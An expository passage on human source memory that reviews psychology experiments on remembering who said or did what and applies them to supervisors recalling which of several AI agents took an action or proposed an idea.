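Symeonidou, Lee and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory*, measured both kinds of source memory. Their participants saw 45 words, each on one of nine background images: three of lakes, three of car races and three of garbage. In the test they chose among all nine images or answered "new". Choosing the wrong lake still counted as knowing the category. In their model, a person who recognises a word remembers the exact image with probability $d$. If that fails, she remembers the category with probability $P$ and guesses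 the image within it. If she remembers neither, she guesses both.

For two coding agents and two testing agents, with even guessing, the proportion correct among recognised actions is

$$p = d + (1-d)\left[\frac{P}{2} + \frac{1-P}{4}\right]$$

A supervisor with $d = 0.2$ and $P = 0.5$ scores 50%, as does one with $d = 0.33$ and no partial memory. The simple correction gives 0.33 for both. But the first supervisor picks an agent of the right kind in 60% of her errors, and the second in only a third.

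The examiner has to decide in advance what counts as a kind, such as the agents' role, their underlying model or the project they work on. Each choice may give a different result. Symbols vary between studies. Metzger and colleagues use $c$ for remembering the specific website and $d$ for remembering whether it was an AI or a human one, so their $d$ corresponds to $P$ here.

### How many people and how many actions

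A test with 60 real actions measures one person's source memory only roughly. Suppose a supervisor recognises all 60 on a balanced four-agent test and attributes 30 to the right agent. The 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 37% to 63%, so her source memory could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.50. This range is much too wide for ranking individual supervisors.

Comparing groups takes more people than most companies could find. Berres and colleagues calculated that 130 people in two groups, each judging 60 old and 30 new items, would give a 96% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 in source memory. Symeonidou and colleagues had at least an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 with 67 participants and 60 test words each, though every participant saw all three categories of image. *Trustworthy Tricksters* planned for 104 people, each giving 80 answers, to have a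 95% chance of detecting a small effect.

Source memory is harder to estimate than item memory, because only recognised items provide information about it. Heck and colleagues simulated tests of 50 people, with 16 items from each of two sources and 32 new ones. On average, the 95% interval for item memory ran from 0.58 to 0.65, and the interval for source memory from 0.57 to 0.88.

Answers from one person also tend to resemble each other, so extra questions can't fully replace extra people. If ten supervisors answer 60 questions each, and any two answers by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the 600 answers carry about as much information as $600/(1 + 59 \times 0.05)$, or roughly 150, independent ones. With so few people, it is better to compare each supervisor's own answers across conditions, such as two screen layouts.

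Hierarchical models estimate parameters for each person and assume that these come from a common distribution, so the estimates for people with little data draw partly on the group's data. This can change the conclusion. When Berres and colleagues pooled everyone's answers, sleep appeared to improve both item memory and source memory, but the improvement in item memory was not significant in the hierarchical analysis. The starting assumptions also matter when there are few answers per person. Sarafoglou and colleagues showed that the default settings in TreeBUGS, the software by Heck and colleagues, treat perfect source memory and no source memory as the most likely values for an individual before any data come in.

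Actions can also be related. In *The AI Memory Gap*, the model reproduced the average answers well but not how answers varied together, perhaps because some texts revealed their source more clearly than others. Five actions from one outage are similarly related, since a supervisor who remembers that Deployer caused the outage will probably get all five right. The examiner should therefore draw actions from many separate events.

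### Limits of the model

The thresholds are a simplification, since memory strength varies continuously. Signal-detection models, the main alternative, represent this variation. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared the two approaches in five experiments and concluded that both are valid ways to measure source memory and bias.

A supervisor can perform well even with a low $d$. If she works out from the agents' roles that only Deployer could have changed the live site, the model counts her correct answer as a guess. The examiner should therefore report her accuracy on the natural mix next to the estimate of her memory.

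The model also has no branch for remembering the wrong agent. If the supervisor is sure that Coder switched off the login test when another agent did it, the model treats her answer as a guess. Confidence ratings can distinguish false memories from guesses, but the examiner has to read them alongside the log. In *The AI Memory Gap*, confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.12 for the source of an idea and 0.22 for the source of a text). A wrong answer that she rates at 95 deserves more attention than one she rates at 20, because she is unlikely to check it.

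## How well people remember which of several sources said something

In the 1970s, social psychologists began testing how well people remember who said what, to find out whether people sort strangers by race and sex without meaning to. They took misattributed statements as evidence of this sorting. Researchers now call the method the "Who said what?" paradigm. It resembles a supervisor's position fairly closely, since several sources take turns making several statements each, and someone later has to match the statements to the sources.

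### Confusing speakers of the same kind

The method dates from *Categorical and contextual bases of person memory and stereotyping* (Taylor, Fiske and colleagues, 1978), which reported three studies with 207 students. In the first, 21 white students heard a recorded 15-minute discussion in which six men, three black and three white, planned the publicity for a play. Each man made six suggestions, and his photograph appeared on the wall while he spoke. Afterwards the students had to match all 36 suggestions to the photographs, guessing where they didn't know.

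On average, the students matched about 25 of the 36 suggestions to the wrong speaker, when guessing would have produced 30 errors. In 49% of the errors, they chose another man of the same race as the speaker. Random errors would have produced 40%, because two of the five wrong choices were men of the same race. Only one student reported deliberately using race as a memory aid. The researchers had warned about half the students that they would have to match suggestions to speakers. Those students got 11.6 right on average and the others 9.7, a difference too small to be statistically significant among 21 people.

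In the second study, 46 students heard three men and three women suggest ways to raise voter turnout. They matched about 41% of the suggestions to the right speaker, compared with 17% expected by chance. In a little over half of their errors, they chose another speaker of the same sex as the right one. This time the warning did reduce errors. The recording was shorter and the speakers more or less listed their suggestions, which probably made them easier to memorise.

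The students credited one particularly striking woman with more suggestions than anyone else, although all six speakers had made the same number. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that people remembered a black speaker's comments better when the other five speakers were white than when the group was evenly mixed. A supervisor with five coding agents and one deployment agent may therefore keep track of the deployment agent best, but she may also credit a conspicuous agent with work it didn't do.

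Counting errors can mislead because someone who has forgotten a statement altogether picks a speaker at random, and her random errors look like evidence that she ignored the speakers' race or sex. Klauer and Wegener (1998), in *Unraveling social categorization in the "Who said what?" paradigm*, addressed this with a multinomial model of the kind described above for testing supervisors, and validated it in five experiments. *Characterizing social categorization*, a dissertation on the method, explains that they added new statements to the test and let people answer "new". The standard version now has eight speakers, four from each of two categories, who make six statements each. The test mixes those 48 statements with 48 new ones.

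People can do much better than Taylor's students. In *Who Do We Remember?*, Chaudhuri, Bobrow and Chatterjee (2026) showed 497 people eight faces with three short statements each, such as "I read poetry", for ten seconds at a time. After a brief filler task, the participants took a surprise test. They made 5,143 errors, so they matched about 57% of the statements to the right face, compared with 12.5% by chance.

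The faces differed in sex, race and whether they had a burn scar. On average, about 65% of a person's errors were to a face of the same sex as the correct one, 48% to one of the same race, and 42% to one with the same scar status. Random errors would have produced 43% in each case. People therefore confused faces of the same sex much more often than chance would predict, and faces of the same race slightly more often. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that the result for scars may reflect contrast or avoidance, but it is very close to chance, and a simpler reading is that the scars, though obvious, did not affect which faces people confused.

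*The correct way to test the hypothesis* (Pietraszewski, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants saw speakers whose shirt colours meant nothing, and shirt colour didn't affect which speakers they confused. Other participants saw the same photographs, but for them the colours marked two hostile sports teams. These participants confused teammates with each other, even when the test photographs no longer showed the shirts. They also grouped speakers less by race, which cut across the teams. If this carries over, a supervisor who starts to think of her agents by project will begin to confuse agents on the same project, and colour-coding the agents won't help her much if the colours stand for nothing she uses.

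Pietraszewski also warns that a faulty error correction biased the effect sizes in some earlier studies of this type. The tendency to confuse similar speakers is better established than its exact strength, which also varies with how each experiment presents its speakers.

### Six websites and a surprise test

Metzger and colleagues applied the method to AI sources. They recruited 101 native German speakers aged 18 to 50 online and asked them to imagine researching facts for a pub quiz. Participants read short descriptions of six websites, three with text written by AI, as on a chatbot site, and three with text written by people, as in an online encyclopedia. They then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the sites. The researchers assigned statements to sites at random, so participants could not infer the source from the content.

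After a filler task, the participants took a surprise memory test. It mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they named one of the six websites or answered "new".

Participants remembered the statements well. The estimated probability of detecting whether a statement was old or new was 0.79. With guesses included, this implies that they judged about 88% of the old statements and 9% of the new ones to be old. But the probability of remembering the specific website was only 0.01 for the AI sites and 0.05 for the human ones. When they didn't remember the specific website, the probability of remembering whether it was an AI or a human site was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human sites.

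These estimates make it possible to work out how often someone who recognised a statement from an AI site would have named the right site:

$$P(\text{right site}) = c + (1-c)\left[\frac{d}{3} + (1-d)\,\frac{a}{3}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the probability of remembering the site, $d$ is the probability of remembering that it was an AI site, and $a$ is the probability of guessing an AI site, which was 0.51. Each category has three sites, so a guess within the correct category has a one in three chance of being right. With $c = 0.01$ and $d = 0$, the probability of choosing the correct site is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.17$, or about 18%, compared with 17% for choosing at random among six sites. For statements from human sites, the same formula gives about 22%, with 0.49 as the probability of guessing a human site.

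People who clearly remembered a statement had almost no idea which AI site it came from. The finding that they didn't even remember the category is a little less certain, because the estimate has a standard error of 0.06 and the true probability of remembering the category could be around 0.1. The researchers also pooled everyone's answers, which hides any differences between participants.

The more serious limits concern what the participants were doing. Nobody had asked them to attend to the sources, and a quiz answer earned the same point whichever source it came from. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up with more noticeable sources. The participants also weren't acting as supervisors. A supervisor can correct, restrict or question an agent, which gives her reasons to notice its name.

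Lack of warning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chaudhuri's participants weren't warned either. The table compares the experiments and includes results from the young adults whom Simons and colleagues tested with four speakers. The last column applies the simple correction for even guessing.

| Experiment | Sources | Statements | Matched to the right source | Expected by chance | After correction |
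|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 8 faces | 24 | 57% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Simons and colleagues | 4 speakers | 140 | 51% of those recognised | 25% | 35% |
| Taylor and colleagues, second study | 6 speakers | 18 or 30 | 41% | 17% | 29% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first study | 6 speakers | 36 | 29% | 17% | 15% |
| Metzger and colleagues, human sites | 6 sites in all | 84 in all | 22% of those recognised | 17% | 7% |
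| Metzger and colleagues, AI sites | 6 sites in all | 84 in all | 18% of those recognised | 17% | 1% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show what produces this range. The number of statements probably matters, but it can't explain why people did fairly well with 140 statements from four speakers. The content may matter more. "I read poetry" describes the person who says it, so a reader connects the two, whereas a fact about volleyball has nothing to do with the website that displays it. An agent's message falls between these cases. "I switched off the login test" describes what the agent did, but a supervisor may take in only that the test is off.

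### Who said what in conversation

Supervisors also talk to their agents, so they have to remember whom they told something, which researchers call destination memory. In *Source and destination memory in face-to-face interaction*, groups of 53 and 89 people met in pairs, as in speed dating, and took turns completing phrases with personal information. They remembered who had told them something better than whom they had told, and they remembered the information itself better when they had been the one speaking.

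A supervisor may have the same difficulty with her own instructions. She may remember that she told an agent to stop editing the payment page, but not whether she told Coder or Planner. If she picks the wrong one, she'll assume an agent is ignoring an instruction it never received. This extrapolates from findings about people who sat face to face, and a supervisor who types into a separate window for each agent has somewhat different cues.

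Working together may also change what people remember. In *When non-salient information becomes salient in conversational memory*, Le Bigot, Bangoura and colleagues put 104 students in pairs, separated by a partition. The partners took turns making up sentences from words on a screen. Some pairs were told to build a story together, and the others only to produce sentences that made sense. Each student later wrote down the words they remembered, then marked on a full list whether they or their partner had used each word.

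People usually remember their own words better than a partner's, and emotional words better than neutral ones. In one experiment, both differences shrank in pairs that built a story, because the partner's words and the neutral words became more memorable. A supervisor who works through a problem with an agent may also remember more of its contribution than one who only receives its reports. But the experiment tested only pairs, so it can't show whether she would remember which of several agents said something.

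In an earlier experiment, Le Bigot's group found that emotion improved people's memory for what was said but impaired their memory for who said it, probably because alarming content draws attention away from its source. Other studies have found that emotion helps source memory or makes no difference, so the question is unsettled. If the group's finding holds for supervisors, they would remember a message about a serious outage better than most other messages, but they would be less likely to remember who sent it.

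Even when people attribute a remark to the right speaker, they can misplace it in time. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) discuss John Dean, a lawyer to President Nixon who testified about their conversations during the Watergate scandal. Dean dated a conversation about blackmail money to 13 March 1973, eight days too early, and attributed to Nixon a sentence he never quite said. The psychologist Ulric Neisser nevertheless concluded that the fundamentals of Dean's testimony were correct. A supervisor who misdates a remark by Coder by a few days could investigate the wrong instance of Coder if it restarted between the two dates.

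One experiment did use two artificial speakers. In Feng's *The Role of Source Monitoring in Resolving Cognitive Disequilibrium*, people read texts on controversial topics while listening to a tutor agent and a student agent discuss them. The agents sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. The idea was that disagreement confuses listeners, who might resolve the confusion by tracking who had said what, and learn more as a result.

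The results didn't support that explanation, because source memory did not account for how much people learned. Their prior beliefs were the best predictor of what they remembered from a text. Disagreement between the agents did help people with no strong opinion on the topic remember the wording and summarise the text. So a supervisor who reads an argument between Coder and Tester might learn from it without remembering which agent took which side. But Feng's agents only talked, and the finding is about learning, so it is weak evidence of how accurately people would remember which agent had taken an action.

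### Guessing the usual source

When people forget a source, they tend to choose the one they would expect. Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring*, studied this with household objects. Sixty students saw 64 objects for four seconds each, labelled as being in a kitchen or a bathroom. Half were in the expected room, like a toothbrush in the bathroom, and half were not, like shampoo in the kitchen. The students knew that they had to memorise both the object and the room. Their test added 32 new objects, and they gave these answers:

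| Where the object had been | "Expected room" | "Unexpected room" | "Not shown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the expected room | 1,138 | 323 | 459 |
| In the unexpected room | 405 | 987 | 528 |
| Nowhere, because it was new | 137 | 70 | 1,713 |

The bottom row shows guessing alone. Students mistook 207 new objects for ones they had seen and said 66% of them had been in the expected room, although neither room had contained them.

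In one of Schaper and Bayen's experiments, participants named the right room for 78% of the objects they correctly recognized from expected rooms and 71% of those from unexpected rooms. Correcting for guessing reversed the order, with an estimated probability of remembering the room of 0.27 for expected rooms and 0.63 for unexpected ones. The estimate for expected rooms is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.51, but memory was reliably better for unexpected rooms in both experiments. In other studies, expectation has sometimes made no difference to source memory.

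*Trustworthy Tricksters* describes one explanation, the schema-plus-tag model. During a test, people fill in typical details whether or not they encountered them, so they can't easily tell which ones they remember and which they have assumed. An atypical detail doesn't follow from what they already know, and they store it separately, as a kind of tag.

The students expected the opposite. After each object, they estimated how likely they were to remember its room, and 55 of the 60 gave higher estimates for expected rooms. Psychologists call this the metamemory expectancy illusion (metamemory is what people believe about their own memory). Many people already believe before they start that they will remember expected pairs better. Expected pairs are also easier to take in, and people seem to mistake that ease for a sign that they will remember them.

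Explaining the illusion to people helps only some of them. Schaper and Bayen played another 60 students a seven-minute recording about it and questioned them to check that they understood. Forty of them still predicted better memory for expected rooms. A repeat with 121 students gave almost the same result, with 56 of 60 making the mistake without the explanation and 39 of 61 with it. Taking the memory test also seemed to help, since the uninformed students in the first experiment no longer rated their memory for expected rooms as significantly better afterwards.

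The illusion also affects what people choose to check. In related experiments, participants more often chose to study the unexpected pairs again, because they thought they would forget them. A supervisor with the same belief would look up the surprising actions in the log and trust her memory for the typical ones, even though she may mostly be guessing about those.

Knowing about the sources in advance can reduce the bias towards the expected source. Hicks and Cockman found in 2003 that people showed this bias if they learned the relevant facts about the sources after studying the material, but not if they knew them beforehand. Bayen and Kuhlmann found in 2011 that this protection required full attention during study. Supervisors usually know their agents' roles in advance, but they often read messages while doing something else. Schaper and Bayen's students already knew where toothbrushes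 belong, and they still leaned towards the expected room.

The less a supervisor remembers about which agent said something, the more her answers depend on what she thinks each agent usually does. If her source memory were as poor as that of Metzger's participants, her answers would mainly reflect those expectations.

### An agent with a reputation for errors

Expectations can come from an agent's history as well as its role. Suppose Coder breaks the program several times in its first week, and the supervisor comes to think of it as the careless one. Over the next month, the four agents make 30 errors, 10 of them Coder's. The supervisor remembers all 30 errors, but remembers which agent was responsible for only 40% of them. For the rest, she guesses Coder 70% of the time.

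She correctly remembers four errors as Coder's. Of the 18 errors whose source she has forgotten, she assigns about 12.6 to Coder. In total she attributes nearly 17 errors to Coder, which made only 10, and about half of those attributions are wrong. The other three agents now look better than they are, and the month's errors seem to confirm what she already thought.

Whether Coder ever recovers depends on how she guesses. On one account of source guessing, called probability matching, people choose each source about as often as they believe it occurs. If she does this, and updates her belief every month, then

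$$s_{\text{new}} = m\,p + (1-m)\,s_{\text{old}}$$

where $s$ is the share of errors she attributes to Coder, $p$ is Coder's true share and $m$ is the probability that she remembers the source. With $m = 0.4$ and $p = 1/3$, her estimate falls from 70% to 55% after one month, then to 47% and 41%. The bad reputation gradually fades, because the errors she does remember correctly keep pulling her estimate towards the truth.

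If she instead names the most likely culprit every time she has forgotten, she attributes 22 of the 30 errors to Coder each month, and the reputation never fades. It also never fades if she guesses in proportion but has no source memory, because with $m = 0$ her estimate next month is the one she started with. These figures are invented and real supervisors won't follow either rule exactly, but the example shows why even modest source memory is useful.

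In *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* (Mieth, Schaper and colleagues, 2020), people played a game for real money against partners who looked trustworthy or untrustworthy and who either cooperated or cheated. After each round, the players predicted how well they would remember what the partner had done. On average, they expected to remember behaviour better when it matched the partner's face, but earlier experiments had found better memory for behaviour that didn't match, such as cheating by someone who looked honest.

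In *Trustworthy Tricksters*, students saw 50 faces with labels such as "scientist" or "trickster", each followed by a description of something good or bad the person had done. The students who most feared being exploited remembered good behaviour by people with bad labels better than the other students did, but had no such advantage for those people's bad behaviour. In a second study, people with this fear also revised their opinion more when someone with a bad label turned out to be trustworthy. A wary supervisor might therefore notice and remember when Coder does something unusually careful, which would give Coder another way to recover its reputation.

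Both experiments showed people a face and asked what that person had done. After an incident, a supervisor has the reverse task, because she knows what happened and needs to name the agent. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how she would remember Coder's record than about which agent she would name for a particular error. The kitchen and bathroom objects are a closer comparison for naming the agent.

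These results suggest that she should be most careful when an attribution seems obvious. If she remembers Coder making an error that she would expect from Coder, her confidence is weak evidence that she is right, because she would probably have given the same answer with no memory of the source. If she remembers Deployer making it, contrary to her expectations, she is less likely to be guessing.

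### Applying the results to supervisors

A brief literature search found no experiment on how well supervisors remember which of several AI agents did what, though one may exist. The closest studies each differ from that situation in an important way. Metzger's participants saw websites and had no need to use the source, Feng's agents talked but did no work, and *The AI Memory Gap* tested whether people could distinguish their own contributions from those made with a single chatbot.

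The direction of the errors is more likely than their size to carry over to AI agents. People have confused speakers who shared a sex, race or sports team, so a supervisor will probably confuse two coding agents with each other more often than with a deployment agent. People also favour the source they expect when the sources are rooms, which suggests that this tendency doesn't depend on human speakers.

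Neither Metzger's 18% nor Chaudhuri's 57% is a sensible estimate for a supervisor of AI agents, because her situation differs from the experiments in several ways and it isn't clear which matters most. She may work with the same agents for months, whereas most of these participants had a few minutes with strangers. The agents' roles also give her clues that the experimenters deliberately removed. But she may see a hundred actions a day, be asked about one of them a week later, and have been busy with something else when it happened.

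The memory advantage for unexpected sources is the least certain to carry over to the oversight of AI agents, because people have to notice a source before it can surprise them. Schaper and Bayen's students looked at each object and its room for four seconds and knew they would need to remember both. The supervisor in the invented case paid too little attention to who had sent the message about the login test for Tester's name to surprise her.

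## Mistaking an agent's idea or decision for one's own, and the reverse

The supervisor may remember Planner's decision as her own, or her own instruction as Deployer's idea. Psychologists call the first error cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. A person forgets where an idea came from and takes it for a new idea of their own. In the best-known case outside the laboratory, a US court held George Harrison liable for copying an earlier song in "My Sweet Lord", even though it found that he had done so subconsciously.

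### Taking turns and remembering later

In 1989 Brown and Murphy devised the procedure that most later researchers have followed. Groups of four students took turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of birds. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples. Finally, each student tried to think of new examples that nobody had given. A student could take someone else's idea at any of the three stages, by repeating it in the first round, recalling it as their own, or offering it as new.

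*The Eureka Error* (Preston and Wegner, 2007) puts the rate of these errors at about 3% to 9%. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) reports that students made them more often than chance would predict at all three stages, and that the rate reached 9% when they were producing new examples. The proportion of students who made at least one error was much higher, because each student gave many answers. A passage by the psychologist Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian (2014), puts it at 75% when students recalled their own examples and 70% when they produced new ones. Someone who gives 20 answers with a 7% chance of error on each has a 77% chance of making at least one.

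Some of these errors may not have been real memory failures. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required students to recall as many examples as they had originally given, so some students may have filled gaps with answers they doubted. Participants still claimed others' ideas when later researchers let them leave gaps.

People can also think of a common answer independently. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998) reports an experiment in which people repeated real examples of a category more often than chance would predict, but did not repeat fictitious ones. If Coder suggests retrying failed payments and a supervisor suggests the same thing a week later, she may have thought of it herself because it is an obvious idea.

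People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they claimed or repeated its words substantially more often than Brown and Murphy's students did with each other's examples. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that people are worse at remembering a machine's contributions.

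Elliman describes experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks in which people repeated old ideas as new ones more often under time pressure, and less often when they were instructed to check carefully where each idea had come from. In another experiment she describes, people heard proposals for reducing traffic accidents, attributed either to town planners or to students. They later offered 13% of the planners' ideas as their own new ones, compared with 8% of the students'. A supervisor may therefore be more likely to mistake an agent's suggestion for her own idea if she respects that agent.

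### Improving someone else's idea

In real life, people who mistake someone else's idea for their own have usually spent time on it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added a step like this to the experiment. After a group had produced ideas, participants imagined and rated a quarter of them, wrote improvements to another quarter, heard a third quarter again, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall the ideas they had originally contributed.

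Participants were significantly more likely to claim other people's ideas as their own after improving them, but not after imagining them. Elliman reports that in a later study by Stark and Perfect, participants claimed 8.8% of the other people's ideas they had improved, 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had only heard again.

Stark and colleagues then offered money for avoiding such errors. According to Elliman, 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody earned the reward.

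Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested whether people claim improved ideas because they have adapted them to their own lives. Groups of four proposed unusual uses for objects such as a brick. Participants then improved some ideas for their own use and others for an older adult's. A second experiment used ideas for improving student life. In a full group, each treatment applied to four of a participant's own ideas and twelve of other people's. A week later, participants recalled these average numbers of ideas as their own:

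| What the participant did with the idea | Own ideas, first experiment | Others' ideas, first experiment | Own ideas, second experiment | Others' ideas, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.41 | 0.26 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| Imagined it | 2.81 | 0.50 | 2.38 | 0.66 |
| Improved it for own use | 2.37 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 1.59 |
| Improved it for an older adult | 2.37 | 1.35 | 2.28 | 1.59 |

Participants claimed improved ideas as their own at least twice as often as imagined ones, and it made no difference whom they had improved them for. In the second experiment, about 41% of the improved ideas they listed as their own had come from someone else.

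Earlier work by the same group had ruled out two other explanations. People who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not claim more of them as their own, so extra detail alone doesn't explain the false claims. Ratings from a supposed panel of judges also didn't affect how often people remembered an idea as their own, but the number of improvements they had made to it did. Improving ideas in two separate sessions produced up to 13 times as many false claims as doing nothing.

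Perfect and Stark think the mental work of improving an idea misleads people. Remembered effort usually helps them recognise their own contributions, as it did with the word fragments in Bornstein and LeCompte's experiment. But improving an idea takes much the same kind of thinking as coming up with one. A week later, people remember having thought hard about the brick and conclude that they came up with the idea.

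Marsh and Bower had proposed a simpler explanation, that people's own ideas leave stronger memories than other people's, and that people take any sufficiently strong memory of an idea as a sign that the idea was theirs. Some evidence supports this, since people reacted faster to a partner's words that they later claimed than to those they didn't. But strength alone can't explain the results in the table. Participants recalled their own ideas at least as well after imagining them as after improving them, so imagining an idea seems to strengthen memory about as much as improving it does, yet imagining didn't reliably increase false claims. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, also concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible account.

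If a strong memory were enough to cause this mistake, a supervisor could come to think of Planner's proposal as her own just by reading it often. If the mental work is responsible instead, the risk is greatest for the proposals she reworks.

Even effort unrelated to an idea can make people mistake it for their own. Preston and Wegner had 26 students take turns solving anagrams with a partner while squeezing a handgrip whenever a signal appeared. Sometimes they squeezed while the partner's anagram was on the screen and relaxed as the solution appeared. They later falsely remembered solving 10.5% of those anagrams, compared with 2.8% to 6.2% for other patterns of squeezing. Showing an anagram in a hard-to-read font had a similar effect. Effort followed by relief apparently feels like solving a problem. A supervisor who has been struggling with a fault when Coder's fix arrives goes through the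 same sequence. In Preston and Wegner's later experiments, people made fewer false claims when they paid attention to where the effort had come from.

### Giving one's own ideas away

Brown and Murphy asked students to recall only their own ideas, so their study couldn't detect the opposite error, crediting one's own idea to somebody else. Hollins and colleagues tested for both errors. Forty people worked in pairs, taking turns to name examples of eight categories. Half later tried to recall their own answers and the other half their partner's, once after a day and again after a week, with different categories each time.

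When people tried to list their own answers, 5.7% of what they wrote after a day came from their partner, rising to 13.4% after a week. When they tried to list their partner's answers, 16.3% were their own after a day and 30.6% after a week. People therefore seemed more likely to mistake their own ideas for their partner's than the reverse.

Much of this difference comes from the generation effect, which is people's tendency to remember what they produced themselves better than what they read or heard. Suppose a person recalls 20 of her own ideas and 10 of her partner's, then lists them by source and puts a fifth of each on the wrong list. Her list of the partner's ideas contains 8 correct ones and 4 of her own, so a third of it is wrong. Her list of her own ideas contains 16 correct ones and 2 of the partner's, so only a ninth of it is wrong. The error rates of the two lists differ because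 she recalled more of her own ideas.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, people sorted everything they recalled into two columns, one for their own ideas and one for their partner's. After a week, they put 17.2% of their own ideas and 22.1% of their partner's in the wrong column, but the difference was not reliable. In the other, people wrote down whatever came to mind and marked the answers they thought were wrong. Even when they were trying to recall their partner's answers, they wrote an average of 41 of their own and 35 of their partner's.

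People were also less strict about what they credited to a partner. After a day, words that neither person had said made up 2.7% of what they listed as their own and 11.2% of what they listed as their partner's. Psychologists call this the "it-had-to-be-you" effect, in which people who can't remember producing an answer assume that somebody else did.

The improvement effect can reverse this pattern. Hollins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants credited their own ideas to a partner more often than they claimed the partner's, but only when they hadn't worked on the ideas since. When they had improved the ideas, they claimed the partner's more often. So a supervisor may tend to claim agents' ideas that she has reworked and to credit agents with her own ideas that she never returned to.

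### Ideas and texts made with a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues tested both errors with an AI chatbot. The 184 participants first produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then a sentence explaining each of the 40 ideas. They had to take the words for half the ideas and half the sentences from the chatbot, which sat beside the form. For the rest, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. Each participant therefore produced all four combinations of own or AI idea with own or AI sentence.

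About a week later, participants saw each problem and the finished sentence, but not the original idea. If they remembered working on the solution, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the sentence. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Idea | Sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly | Average confidence about the idea |
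|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The 37.7% in the second row can't come from forgetting and even guessing, which would give at least 50%. In the notation used earlier for testing supervisors, with $d$ for source memory and $g$ for guessing "AI", the probability of crediting an AI idea to AI is

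$$P(\text{"AI"} \mid \text{AI idea}) = d + (1-d)\,g$$

This can fall below 0.5 only if $g$ is below 0.5. If people remembered nothing, they would have to answer "on my own" about 62% of the time to produce the result, and the more they remembered, the more often they would have to answer "on my own" when guessing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 33.6% to 41.9%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When people had written a sentence about the chatbot's idea, they usually claimed the idea as well.

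In a multinomial model fitted to all the answers, people who recognised a solution had a 0.39 probability of remembering the source of its idea and a 0.62 probability of remembering who wrote its sentence. When they had forgotten the source, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. These estimates are averages over all four combinations of idea source and sentence source, and they fit poorly when the two sources differed. The estimates for ideas ($d = 0.39$, $g = 0.43$) imply that people should correctly attribute about 65% of the AI's ideas. They did so for 38% when they had written the sentence themselves and 79% when the chatbot had written it.

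A source memory of 0.39 would give 39% correct answers even if people never guessed "AI". So either they remembered the sources of these ideas less well than average, or they claimed as their own nearly all the ideas whose source they had forgotten. Some may also have falsely remembered coming up with the ideas.

People may have inferred who had the idea from who wrote the sentence. They saw only the sentence in the test, so someone who remembered writing it could reasonably suppose that the idea was hers too. This would also explain why they credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. The other possibility is the improvement effect, since explaining an idea in one's own words is much like working on it. Zindulka and colleagues didn't include ideas that nobody developed further, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

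The higher estimate for sentences also calls for caution, because participants could see the sentences again and may have recognised the chatbot's style. But the researchers note that people who judge by style alone usually identify AI text correctly only 50% to 55% of the time, well below the 79% to 92% here, so style probably doesn't explain most of the higher estimate.

Nobody in the experiment worked with a human partner, so it also doesn't show that people confuse their own contributions with a chatbot's more than with a colleague's. It tested one chatbot, based on GPT-4.1 mini, in a single working session. The ideas were typically three words long and the sentences 26 words, and participants always made the final choice themselves. A supervisor's decisions are usually longer and have consequences, which might make them easier to remember. But she makes many more of them and often leaves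 the details to the agents.

### Confidence in shared work

People's confidence fell much less than their accuracy. They were right about the idea's source 92% of the time when they had done everything themselves, and 38% of the time when they had written about the chatbot's idea. Their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80.

Within each type of work, people's confidence about whose idea it was was somewhat useful only when one source had produced both the idea and the sentence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.23 both when people had worked alone and when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the wording. It was practically zero for people's own ideas in the chatbot's words. For the chatbot's ideas in people's own words, it was −0.09, so people were very slightly more confident when they were wrong. That correlation is too weak to be useful, but it means that a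 supervisor can't rely on feeling unsure when she is wrong.

Confidence was more informative about who had written the sentence, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.28. A supervisor may therefore be a better judge of whether she wrote a line in a plan than of whether the idea in it was hers. If the memory test proposed earlier includes confidence ratings, those for decisions that the supervisor and an agent made together would be worth analysing separately.

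At the end of the experiment, people also overestimated their overall memory accuracy, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Their estimates for ideas did not correlate significantly with their actual accuracy, so a supervisor who says she is good at remembering whose idea something was may be no better at it than others.

### The plan she edited

Suppose Planner drafts a plan for the new error log, and one step stores customers' email addresses with each error. This time the supervisor reads the plan closely. She cuts the storage period from a year to 30 days, restricts who can open the log, and rewrites the step in her own words. Two months later, an auditor asks who decided to store the addresses. She says she did, and describes how carefully she considered it.

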